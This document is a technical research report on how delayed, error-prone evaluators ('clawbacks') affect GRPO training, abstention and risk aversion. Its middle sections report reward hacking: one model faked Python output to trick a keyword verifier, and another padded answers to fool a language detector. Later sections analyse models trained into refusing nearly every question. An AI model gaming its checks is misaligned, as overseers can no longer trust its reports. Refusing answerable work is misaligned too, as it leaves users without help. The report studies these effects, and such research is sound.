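GRPO's effects on individual responses can be very uneven, which averages hide. If all 16 responses in a group are correct and each has a reward of 1, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. If the later evaluator falsely reverses one reward to 0, the average falls to 15/16, or about 0.94, and the standard deviation rises from zero to 0.24. The reversed response then has an advantage of (0 − 0.94)/0.24, or about −3.87, and each of the others has about +0.26.

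On a harder task, where only 4 of the 16 responses are correct, a false reversal leaves 3 rewards of 1 and 13 of 0. The average reward is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.39. The reversed response has an advantage of only −0.48, the same as the 12 incorrect responses.

| Group of 16 responses | Reversed response | Other correct responses | Failed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 correct, none reversed | – | 0 | – |
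| 16 correct, one reversed | −3.87 | +0.26 | – |
| 4 correct, none reversed | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 correct, one reversed | −0.48 | +2.08 | −0.48 |

A false reversal pushes hardest against a response when the model has already mastered the task. With an α of 5%, about 56% of all-correct groups of 16 contain at least one false reversal. Some versions of GRPO discard groups whose rewards are all equal, since there is nothing to learn from them. A false reversal puts an all-correct group back into training, where the only difference in reward the model can learn from is the error.

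When a group has only two reward values, the size of the penalty doesn't affect the advantages. Let a share q of the responses have reward a and the rest a lower reward b. The average is qa + (1 − q)b, so a higher-scoring response lies (1 − q)(a − b) above it. The standard deviation is (a − b)√(q(1 − q)). Dividing that distance by the standard deviation cancels a − b and gives an advantage of √((1 − q)/q). The difference also cancels for a lower-scoring response, so the reversed response in the all-correct group has an advantage of −3.87 whether the evaluator deducts a hundredth of a point or a hundred points (ignoring a tiny constant that trainers add to avoid dividing by zero).

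The size of the penalty matters once a group has three reward values. If the reversed response in the harder task drops to −1 while ordinary failures stay at 0, its advantage falls from −0.48 to −2.32. Training then pushes the policy away from that honest success far more strongly than from an ordinary failure.

A penalty is worse still if the evaluator wrongly reverses every correct response to a task, as it might with a faulty answer key. Without a penalty, all 16 responses in the harder task get zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. With a penalty, the four correct responses have an advantage of −1.73 and the twelve failures have +0.58, so the update favours the failures. These advantages are the same whatever the size of the penalty, because only two reward values remain.

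Some trainers avoid this sensitivity by using Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The single reversed response in the all-correct group then has an advantage of −0.94 instead of −3.87, and the size of a penalty affects the advantage again.

Dividing by the standard deviation is also why false reversals slow down the last stage of learning. With a perfect evaluator, rewards vary less and less as the model approaches mastery, so GRPO magnifies the few remaining failures. False reversals keep the standard deviation from falling below about √(α(1 − α)), so the real failures get less weight. Rad and colleagues calculate that the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is training time. Cutting that error to a hundredth would therefore take about 100 times as long with false reversals, compared with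 10 times as long with a perfect evaluator.

Yet in their experiment, at the same J of 0.3, rejecting correct answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. The formula can explain this too, because the model was failing most of the time. On a problem the model solves 13% of the time, J/σ is about 1.5 when the verifier rejects 70% of correct answers, but only 0.7 when it accepts 70% of wrong ones. The formula assumes large groups, and in groups of eight the difference is smaller but in the same direction. When the model solves nearly every problem, rejecting correct answers does more harm than accepting wrong ones. A laboratory that measured the harm from false reversals on tasks its model mostly fails would therefore underestimate the harm on tasks it mostly passes.

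### Random mistakes and patterned ones

If reversals in the all-correct group are random, each response is equally likely to lose its reward. Given one reversal, a response has an advantage of −3.87 with probability 1/16 and +0.26 with probability 15/16, which averages to zero. The effects cancel out over many groups, but they add variance to the updates, so the model needs more attempts to learn the same thing.

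Systematic errors add up over training. Suppose one response in each group of 16 writes its answer in plain-text notation, and the evaluator always takes back its reward. That notation then gets a credit of −3.87 every time, while every other notation gets a small positive credit. After enough groups, the model stops using plain-text notation, even though it was correct.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly compared random and systematic errors. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract lists of decimal numbers, a task where a program can always determine the right answer. Training ran for up to 500 updates, each using 64 new problems with four attempts per problem. They built specific mistakes into the verifier. One version rejected any correct answer that contained the typesetting code that opens a displayed formula,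 and another rejected correct answers without that code.

| Verifier's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without it | 85.1% | 84.6% |

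Qwen's accuracy hardly changed under any of these mistakes. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random, so the false rejections did more than delay its learning, at least within 500 updates. OLMo's accuracy fell less, to 87.4%, when the verifier accepted half of its wrong answers. That fits the idea that false rejections hurt most once a model usually succeeds, though Qwen scored about two points lower with false acceptances than with false rejections.

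The systematic rejections did little damage to accuracy because the models could avoid them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Its false-rejection rate started close to 100% but dropped quickly, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept writing in English but inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models still improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

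GRPO can learn even when the verifier rejects most responses, because a group in which every response fails, as most early groups did, has zero advantage. When one of four responses was correct and not in English, it received an advantage of +1.73, and the other three received −0.58. A few such responses are enough to start the model's shift away from English.

Measured by accuracy, the English-rejecting verifier caused only a delay, but it ruined the model for anyone who wanted an answer in English. A later evaluator that falsely takes back rewards for one style of honest work could have the same effect. Its measured α would fall during training because the model had stopped producing the work that the evaluator misjudged, so the evaluator would seem to be getting better when it wasn't.

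This escape also works only if the model can earn the reward some other way. If a verifier rejects every answer in a subject, the model gets no useful signal there, and Egashira and colleagues note that the best it can do is stay at its current level. A model that can decline tasks can also escape by declining.

The opposite mistake was much more destructive. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", Qwen learned to write imitation code with a made-up result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Lowering α by letting hacks through may therefore do more harm than good. But the evaluator doesn't have to catch every hack. When the "python" trick worked only half the time, equivalent to a τ of 0.5 for that hack, the models didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

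A slow evaluator can often judge only a fraction of the work. Egashira and colleagues tested something similar by using a perfect verifier for one update in every ten and the faulty one for the rest. This was mostly enough where the faulty verifier had only stalled progress, but preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect verifier on every second update. Its verdicts were immediate and always right, so a late and fallible check at the same frequency could do no better.

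### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Researchers disagree about how much error training can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others. Each problem has three unit tests. With a set probability, they inverted every test result for all attempts at a problem, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. They tried probabilities from 5% to 50%, with three to six runs at each.

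Late in training, the model trained without noise scored 0.890 on average. With error rates up to 20%, the score stayed within one point (0.01) of that. It was 1.4 points lower at 25%, 2.0 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower from 40% on. But the measurements are rough. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse than training without noise to 1.8 points better, and Plesner and colleagues say they haven't established a safe threshold.

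The way they introduced errors also favours the optimistic result. Inverting the rewards of a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one, so at 20% the average update still points the right way, with 60% of its strength. If every attempt in a group was correct, inversion drops all the rewards to zero, which produces no update.

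A false clawback usually changes the reward of only one response in its group. The closest setting in the study inverted the results of single attempts at a rate of 10%. Qwen3 8B's best score during training was then 0.864, compared with 0.900 in clean training, and GLM4 9B's was 0.866, compared with 0.905. Inverting whole groups at the same rate lowered these models' scores by less than one percentage point. The comparison is only suggestive, because the single-attempt figures come from two runs for Qwen and one for GLM4. These flips also turned failures into passes, which a clawback never does.

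Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model in two further runs. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then got worse. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct answers, so their α was below 10%, but a larger share of the answers the smaller judge accepted were wrong. A low α therefore didn't guarantee good training, though these runs don't show why the results differed, because each judge was used in only one run and graded different answers.

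Two models responded very differently to flipped rewards in a study by Lv and colleagues (2025), which Gupta and Joshi review. With rewards flipped for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that the optimistic studies are misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 maths problems whose reference answers were all wrong, having removed any problems whose answers turned out to be correct. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition problems than after training on clean data. When only 10% of the problems had wrong reference answers, accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average. They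 also checked 600 database-query tasks by hand and corrected the faulty ones. Across five models, accuracy was 5% to 12% lower after training on the original tasks than after training on the corrected set.

Their wrong references were mistakes that the same model had made earlier, so on those questions the verifier rejected the correct answer and rewarded an error the model was already prone to make. In this report's notation, α was 1 and τ was below 1 on each of those questions, so J was negative even when the average J across the dataset was well above zero. A positive average can therefore hide a group of tasks on which training pushes the model toward wrong answers.

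A clawback based on the same wrong references would probably do less harm. It can take rewards away but can't give one to a wrong answer that the fast verifier rejected. If the fast verifier had the right reference, the correct answers would lose their rewards and every answer in the group would end with zero reward. The model would then learn neither the right answer nor the error from that question, unless the evaluator added a penalty.

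Purely random flips have also led to large losses. According to Gupta and Joshi, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, depending on the model. The *TinyV* study looked at real mistakes by the rule-based maths checker, nearly all of them rejections of correct answers. Models trained with that checker averaged 51.8%, against 54.5% when a small language model reviewed its rejections. This loss of 2.6 points may be the best available estimate of how much ordinary false rejections lower maths scores, though here too the error came at the first scoring.

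### Reconciling the results

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these findings are compatible. The theory that mistakes only slow learning applies to random flips, whereas the errors in Zhu and Kang's references were systematic.

Part of the remaining conflict comes from the training budget. The theory describes where a model ends up after unlimited training, but real runs stop. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the updates needed to reach the same point. Their models were still improving when training ended, so their experiment confirms that the direction of learning depends on J but doesn't show that noisy runs would have caught up. If a developer's training budget is fixed, slower learning leaves the finished model less accurate.

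Regularisation can make the loss permanent. Many trainers add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's responses become less like those it gave before training. The policy settles where the added penalty would offset any further gain in reward. False reversals shrink that gain, so the policy settles closer to the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty and random errors, the final accuracy is strictly lower than with perfect rewards, however long training lasts.

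How much lower the final accuracy is depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a model starts out right half the time, and the evaluator catches every undeserved reward but also reverses 10% of deserved ones. With β = 1, their formula gives a final accuracy of about 91%, compared with nearly 100% for a perfect evaluator. With β = 0.1, it gives nearly 100% for both, so a weak KL penalty alone would hardly explain a loss of 30 points. Their runs also had a fixed length and lacked clipping, a common limit on the size of each update. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noise by about six points.

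The choice of model also matters. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. In one experiment they describe, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. One proposed explanation is that the model had already seen much of the test. If almost any reward improves a model's score on a test, good results there are weak evidence that it tolerates false rewards.

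The evidence suggests that a later evaluator that falsely reverses 5% or 10% of honest rewards at random is unlikely to ruin a model, provided it also reverses many more undeserved ones. The model will probably be a few points less accurate after a training run of fixed length. The average error rate is a poor guide to the harm when mistakes cluster on particular tasks or styles of work.

### What delay adds

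No training experiment with false clawbacks appears to exist, so all of this evidence comes from verdicts given before the model learned from a response. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, also report that nobody has yet studied errors in checking long agent tasks during training.

Research on delayed feedback deals with a simpler problem. *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses an agent whose rewards arrive after a random delay and don't change once they arrive. The agent updates its estimates as the rewards come in. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes recommendation systems in which the true reward may take weeks to determine, and a method that learns from intermediate signals in the meantime. Those signals resemble provisional rewards, but the later reward is correct by definition.

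Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study something closer to a clawback. In their scheme, audits check whether some of the responses that a verifier accepted were correct, and the trainer uses the results to correct the update. They prove that a trainer using only the verifier's record can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses, so it needs another source of information. In their experiments, which included a language model, partial auditing reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses. But they assume that audits are always right, which sets α to zero, and their correction applies to the current policy.

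We have to infer the effects of a late mistake from the updates themselves. Suppose that on Monday all 16 responses in a group are correct and earn a provisional reward. Their advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from them. On Thursday the later evaluator wrongly takes back the reward for one response, and the trainer recomputes the group. That response now has an advantage of −3.87. Since there was no earlier lesson to cancel, the clawback acts purely as a punishment.

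In the harder group, which had four correct responses, Monday's update did change the model, since each correct response had an advantage of +1.73. To replace Monday's scores with the corrected ones, the trainer should apply only the difference, which is −2.21 for the reversed response, +0.35 for each of the other three correct responses and +0.10 for each incorrect one. If the trainer instead runs the corrected group as if it were new, it credits the other three correct responses twice.

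Even taking back the exact difference doesn't restore the model to where it would have been, because Monday's reward made certain responses more common on Tuesday and Wednesday, and those earned provisional rewards of their own. By the time of the reversal, the rewarded behaviour has had three days to become established. This works in the model's favour when the reversal is false, because the behaviour was honest, but it also lets a hack become established when the reversal is justified.

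By Thursday, the trainer is also updating the current model using a verdict on a response that an older version wrote. GRPO normally handles small mismatches between versions by multiplying the advantage by a ratio r, the probability of each piece of text under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Clipping stops the update when the model has already moved far enough in the intended direction. If r is above a set limit, often around 1.2, a positive advantage has no further effect, but a negative advantage is still multiplied by r and applied.

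This could make late reversals harmful even when they are random. Training tends to make correct responses more probable between Monday and Thursday. Wherever r has passed the limit, clipping removes the small credits for the 15 unreversed responses but leaves the large penalty for the reversed one. The credits and the penalty no longer average to zero, and the net effect is to make correct responses less probable. Rad and colleagues' equation doesn't cover this case, because it assumes fresh responses and updates too small for clipping to matter. Nobody has measured how large the effect would be. A trainer could reduce it by dropping old responses whose ratios have moved too far.

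Delay would also change how a model adapts to a systematic mistake. The models trained with a verifier that rejected English switched to Chinese quickly because every update reflected those rejections. If the rejections had instead come as clawbacks three days later, the models would have earned rewards for English for the first three days. The clawbacks would then have arrived in bulk and continued for three days after the models switched to Chinese, penalising answers they no longer gave.

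## How do false clawbacks teach a model to avoid risk?

When a verifier rejected correct answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. A model that may decline a task has a simpler escape, because an evaluator can't take back the reward for an answer the model never gave. From the outside, a model that declines too often looks averse to risk, but that label covers three different things:

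- The model declines because attempting the task would lose points on average. Given its rewards, that is the right choice.
- The model underrates an honest action because its first few attempts went badly and it then stopped trying.
- The model dislikes variance as such. It would take a certain 0.8 points over an 80% chance of 1 point, though both are worth the same on average.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model little reason to dislike variance, because it favours whatever earns the most reward on average. False clawbacks can cause the other two, and each needs a different remedy.

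### When silence pays better than a correct answer

Suppose a model can either answer a question or say "I don't know". The fast verifier accepts every answer, and the later evaluator then judges it. An answer that keeps its reward earns 1 point, a reversed answer costs λ points, and silence earns 0. If the answer is correct with probability p, the evaluator reverses it with probability pα + (1 − p)τ, so answering earns on average

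1 − (1 + λ)(pα + (1 − p)τ).

Answering beats silence when this is above zero. Writing t for λ/(1 + λ) and rearranging, the model should answer only if

p > (t − 1 + τ) / (τ − α).

This assumes that τ is larger than α. A perfect evaluator has α = 0 and τ = 1, so the threshold is t.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fairer way to score tests that uses the same threshold. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The paper suggests telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. For t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points, which is the case λ = 3 here (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip).

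The proposal works as intended if the grader is right. Kalai and colleagues note that a language model acting as grader may sometimes accept a wrong answer, which lowers τ and makes guessing more attractive. False reversals make guessing less attractive. This table shows how confident a model must be for answering to be worthwhile when the evaluator catches every wrong answer (τ = 1).

| Cost of a reversal (λ) | α = 0 | α = 5% | α = 10% | α = 25% |
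|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53% | 56% | 67% |
| 3 | 75% | 79% | 83% | 100% |
| 9 | 90% | 95% | 100% | Never pays |
| 19 | 95% | 100% | Never pays | Never pays |

With λ = 3 and an α of 10%, the confidence threshold for answering rises from 75% to 83%. Even if the instructions set the threshold at 75%, the model's rewards will train it to stay silent when its confidence is between 75% and 83%. Someone testing the finished model would find it too cautious, although it had adapted correctly to a faulty evaluator.

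At an α of 25%, a model that is certain of its answer only breaks even by giving it, and a model with any doubt does better by staying silent. Above 25%, silence is best however confident the model is. The general limit is α = 1/(1 + λ), where the average reward for a correct answer, 1 − α(1 + λ), falls to zero. This limit doesn't depend on τ, so catching more wrong answers can't make it worthwhile to give correct ones. The limit would also stay the same if the fast verifier rejected some wrong answers without a penalty, though when α is below the limit, the model would need less confidence to answer.

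False reversals have the same effect as a larger penalty. If α is 10% and λ is 3, a correct answer earns 0.6 points on average and a wrong one still loses 3, which is the same 5 to 1 ratio as under a perfect evaluator that deducts 5. The effective penalty is λ/(1 − α(1 + λ)), which rises slowly at first and then very fast. With λ = 3, it is 3.75 at an α of 5%, 7.5 at 15% and 15 at 20%. A designer who tunes the penalty on tasks with few false reversals could therefore get a model that avoids risk far more after moving to tasks with slightly more of them.

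Missed errors can hide the effect of false clawbacks. If λ is 3 and the evaluator catches only 80% of wrong answers, an α of 5% gives a threshold of 73%, slightly below the intended 75%. If a developer then improved detection to 100% without reducing α, the threshold would rise to 79%, and the model would start declining questions that it used to answer. The two kinds of mistake cancel exactly when α = (1 − τ)/λ, where τ is the share of wrong answers the evaluator catches.

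Without a penalty (λ = 0), false clawbacks never make silence the better choice if silence earns nothing, because even a small chance of keeping a reward is worth more. But some designs give a small reward for an honest "I don't know", and an agent choosing between tasks can pick an easier one with a safer reward. If the safe option earns 0.5, λ is 0 and τ is 1, the model needs a confidence of at least 0.5/(1 − α) to choose the riskier option, so false clawbacks move some work to the safe option even without a penalty.

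### How training finds the threshold

A policy has to learn this threshold from updates, and the group comparisons in GRPO can teach it fairly directly. For example, suppose λ = 3 and a group contains 16 responses to one task, 12 that answer correctly and 4 that decline to answer. The advantages depend on how many of the correct answers the evaluator falsely reverses.

| Correct answers reversed | Advantage of a kept answer | Advantage of a reversed answer | Advantage of declining |
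|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | +0.58 | – | −1.73 |
| 1 of 12 | +0.50 | −3.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 of 12 | +0.67 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 4 of 12 | +0.76 | −1.68 | +0.15 |

A single false reversal removes about 70% of the training pressure against declining to answer. Reversing three answers, a quarter of the correct ones, removes all of it, which matches the limit from the formula. With four false reversals, training makes "I don't know" more probable on a task where every answer was right.

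*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) observed this kind of pressure in models trained to answer factual questions with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In groups that contained an abstention, abstaining became more common during training when all the answers were wrong and less common when at least one was correct. If an evaluator falsely reverses the verdict on the only correct answer in such a group, the group will encourage abstention instead of discouraging it.

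One comparison by Wei and colleagues comes close to showing what false rejections can do. With a language model as verifier, Llama-3.1-8B ended up answering 56.6% of the questions in the CRAG test set correctly and 19.4% wrongly, and it abstained on the other 24.0%. When they replaced the language model with a simple rule-based verifier, only 3.6% of the responses were wrong, but the truthfulness score (the correct share minus the wrong share) was −3.6. Almost no answers can have been correct, so the model must have abstained about 96% of the time.

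With a penalty of one point, a model that is certain of its answer does best to stay silent only if α is at least 50%. Rule-based checkers can reach such rates when answers are phrases, as on the general-science questions in Gupta and Joshi's survey. A much lower rate could have started the decline. Before training, Llama's answers on CRAG were right about 53% of the time, just above the 50% threshold, so an α of about 5% would have made its average answer worth less than silence. The claim that false rejections caused the collapse is an inference. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the language model's ability to recognise partly correct answers and subtle errors. The rule also scored each answer immediately, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of delay.

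A large penalty can produce the same collapse even when the evaluator makes no mistakes. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. A program had the solution to every puzzle. They varied only the penalty for a wrong answer.

| Penalty (λ) | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost never abstained, about 15% of answers wrong |
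| 1, 2 or 5 | Abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, under 2% wrong |
| 10 | Abstained on about 10% of easy puzzles and over 95% of hard ones, under 1% wrong |
| 20 | Abstained on everything |

When α is about 21%, a nominal penalty of 3 has an effective penalty of 20, meaning that correct and wrong answers get the same ratio of rewards as they would from a perfect evaluator with a penalty of 20. A designer could therefore choose a moderate penalty and still create the incentives under which the model answered nothing here. The comparison is loose, because false reversals also add noise and shrink the reward for a correct answer.

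Models don't always follow such incentives closely. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with a rescaled version of the same scoring and found no consistent gains from the reinforcement learning changes they compared. Their runs were short, with 504 questions and 252 updates each. A separate component trained to decide which answers to release worked better on one set of trivia questions, but on another set, NQ-Open, it still scored lower than a system that always abstained.

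Terven and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched a listed one after normalisation, which they note can reject valid answers. Some of the advantage of abstaining on NQ-Open may therefore come from the grader's mistakes. *KARL* (2026), which proposes another training method for abstention, reports that methods with an explicit reward for abstaining tend to refuse too often and lose accuracy. Some of these extra refusals could be a correct response to false rejections, but comparing refusal rates can't separate that effect from the effect of the abstention reward.

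### The hot stove effect

At a penalty of 20, a model could still earn more by answering some puzzles than by always abstaining. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the model trained at λ = 10 with a penalty of 20, it earned 0.559 points per puzzle, while always abstaining earns zero. The same small model could evidently learn to answer some puzzles reliably enough to outweigh the penalty. The model trained at λ = 20 still ended up always abstaining, so the rewards alone don't explain its behavior.

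Research on how people and organisations learn offers a possible explanation. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) argued that learning from experience can produce behaviour that observers usually attribute to a trait, such as an aversion to risk or an unwillingness to change. They called this the hot stove effect, after a cat that jumps on a hot stove once and afterwards won't jump even on a cold one (retold in Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*).

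The effect arises because a learner's choices determine what it finds out. It keeps choosing an action that looks better than it is and soon discovers the mistake, but it avoids an action that looks worse than it is and gets no further evidence about it.

A small model shows how strong the effect can be. A learner chooses between an honest action and a safe one that always earns 0.5 points. The honest action always deserves 1 point, but with probability α a false clawback reduces the reward to 0. The learner keeps choosing the honest action until that action's average reward falls below 0.5, then switches permanently to the safe one.

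Each kept reward puts the learner half a point ahead of what the safe action would have paid, and each reversal puts it half a point back. It gives up once it is one step behind. Let h be the probability that this ever happens. The first attempt is reversed with probability α, and the learner gives up at once. Otherwise it is one step ahead and has to fall back two steps, which happens with probability h². So

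h = α + (1 − α)h².

When α is below 50%, the solution that applies is h = α/(1 − α). If the honest action earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, α is 40% and the learner abandons the action for good with probability 2/3, even though its average reward is higher than the safe action's. If it earns 1 with probability 0.8, the chance of abandoning it is 1/4.

| False-reversal rate (α) | Average reward without a penalty | Abandoned, no penalty | Abandoned, 1-point penalty |
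|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 11% | 33% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 25% | 75% |
| 40% | 0.60 | 67% | 100% |

The last column shows what happens if each reversal also subtracts a point. A reversal then sets the learner back three steps instead of one, and the chance of abandoning the honest action triples. At an α of 20%, the honest action is still the better choice, averaging 0.6 after penalties, but three in four learners give it up. At 40%, the penalties lower its average to 0.2, and giving it up is correct.

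Most of the danger lies in the first few attempts. At an α of 20% without a penalty, the probability that the behaviour is eliminated drops from 1/4 to about 1 in 1,000 once the learner is four steps ahead, because it then has to fall back five. False clawbacks are therefore much more likely to eliminate a behaviour that a model has just started trying than one that has succeeded many times.

More careful exploration reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Even a learner that follows the best possible policy for exploring can come to prefer a sure option over an uncertain one of equal value, because at some point the reward it would give up by testing again exceeds the likely gain. The bias can also go the other way when false reversals are rare but carry a large penalty. Suppose α is 5% and the penalty is 9, so that the honest action is worth 0.5 on average, the same as the safe one. After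 ten attempts, 60% of learners have never had a reversal and value the honest action at a full point. Those learners would take too much risk until their first penalty.

People don't always show the effect either. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert had participants choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs changed over time. The typical participant did not become risk averse.

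### Does the effect carry over to model training?

The learner in the example keeps an average for each action and drops an action completely. A policy keeps no such averages, and because it samples its responses, it still occasionally produces one that training has made unlikely. If a response's probability falls to 1%, about 15% of groups of 16 samples will contain it at least once. If it falls to 0.1%, fewer than 2% will.

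Continuing to sample an option that seems worse weakens the effect, but some of it remains if the learner samples that option less often. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extended the theory to such learners, which still correct overestimates of an option's value sooner than underestimates.

In policy training, the bias appears as slow recovery. With the simplest training methods and two possible responses, the average pressure on the odds between them is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the probability of the honest response. This pressure is about 25 times weaker at π = 1% than at π = 50%. A run of false clawbacks can therefore quickly make an honest behaviour rare. Training then needs much longer to bring the behaviour back, and may end before it does.

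Mohamadi and colleagues recorded one such recovery. At a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around update 80, then fell to about 10% by update 300. Even at the peak, the model answered enough puzzles to learn from. Each update used 256 puzzles with eight responses to each, and about two-thirds of the puzzles were easy, so answering 3% of the time gave roughly 40 answers to easy puzzles per update. Their evaluator was always right. With false reversals, those 40 answers would have provided a weaker training signal, and recovery would have taken longer or failed.

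The run with a penalty of 20 did not recover, and the training method may be part of the reason. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight gives an answer and the other seven abstain, the answer's advantage is +0.875 if it is correct and −17.5 if it is wrong, so one mistake cancels 20 correct answers. Answers in the wrong format or beyond the length limit were penalized half as much as wrong ones, which added to the pressure to abstain.

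In standard GRPO, by contrast, the size of the penalty cancels out when only one response in a group answers. In a group of 16, that answer has an advantage of +3.87 if it keeps its reward and −3.87 if the evaluator reverses it, so training favours answering whenever more than half of such answers keep their reward. This protects a nearly silent model from the hot stove effect, but it also makes the designer's penalty irrelevant and would bring back guesses that are right only 60% of the time. If every response in a group abstains, neither method produces an update, so a completely silent model stays silent.

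Two other common features of training should help, though this is inferred from how they work, not from an experiment. An entropy bonus is a small extra reward for keeping many responses probable, so the policy keeps sampling an action that has done badly. A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model, should help if that model was willing to attempt the task. The recovery at a penalty of 10 happened without a KL penalty.

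The trainer can also give the model evidence about the tasks it declines. Learners take more risks when they are told what reward the option they rejected would have earned, because they can discover that they were wrong to avoid it. A trainer could remove the option of declining from a small random share of tasks and score the answers with the usual evaluator. If the answers earn more than declining would, the model is underestimating their reward, and more such attempts should correct it. If they earn less, the model has good reason to decline, and further attempts will only confirm this. The trainer should then have a more careful evaluator judge the same answers and, if they are mostly correct, lower α or the penalty.

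Nobody appears to have tested the hot stove effect directly on language models. The closest experiments study models that learn within a conversation from a record of earlier choices and results, while their weights stay fixed. A deployed agent with a memory would learn from a clawback in this way, but training changes the weights.

These experiments suggest different responses to a false clawback. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that small early differences between options become stable preferences that new evidence hardly changes. An agent like that might never return to an action whose early results were unlucky. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), the models' choices over 100 rounds matched a rule based on the most recent results 78% to 91% of the time, a much stronger recency bias than people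 show. Such an agent would overreact to a recent clawback, but it might soon forget it if it kept seeing results for both options.

Other results go against the effect. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) found that models learned more from better-than-expected results than from worse-than-expected ones, at least when the prompt implied that they had chosen the option themselves. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools. Once a failed call and its error message were in the record, all six became more likely to write exactly the same call again. When the models always chose the most probable output at each step, they repeated the call word for word in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of this came from copying text already in the record, regardless of the error message's content.

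### What pay clawbacks did to executives

Only clawbacks of executives' pay have a long record in practice. Since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, American law has allowed the recovery of bonuses based on published earnings that a company later has to correct. Many boards then added their own clawback provisions to executives' contracts.

Between 2005 and 2014, companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small American firms, took less risk if they had clawback provisions than if they didn't. They invested and financed themselves more cautiously, and the difference was larger among small firms. It is unclear whether this was a drawback, because the provisions were partly meant to reduce excessive risk, and a lower average doesn't show whether executives gave up reckless projects or good ones.

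Biddle, Chan and Joo (2024), in *Clawback adoptions, managerial compensation incentives, capital investment mix and efficiency*, studied 136 voluntary clawback adoptions between 2005 and 2012 by firms that spent heavily on research and development, and compared them with similar firms. After adoption, firms whose executives depended more on performance pay spent less on research and more on buildings and equipment. Total investment did not change significantly, but it became less efficient. It responded less to the firm's opportunities, and research spending produced less revenue.

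Accounting rules help explain the shift. Research spending reduces earnings immediately and pays off late, if at all. A firm can spread the cost of a machine over many years, while the machine raises earnings soon and fairly predictably. An executive who can no longer safely improve reported earnings through accounting choices can still do so by buying machines instead of paying researchers. The shift was strongest in firms that had been prone to misreporting, which suggests that it was only partly a retreat from risk and that executives were also replacing one way of protecting their bonuses with another.

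The evidence is mixed. Biddle and colleagues report that their result disappears if they pretend the firms adopted clawbacks two or three years earlier than they did, which makes a pre-existing trend a less likely explanation. But Babenko and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, found no significant change in research spending. Firms that adopt clawbacks voluntarily may also differ from other firms in ways that matching can't correct for.

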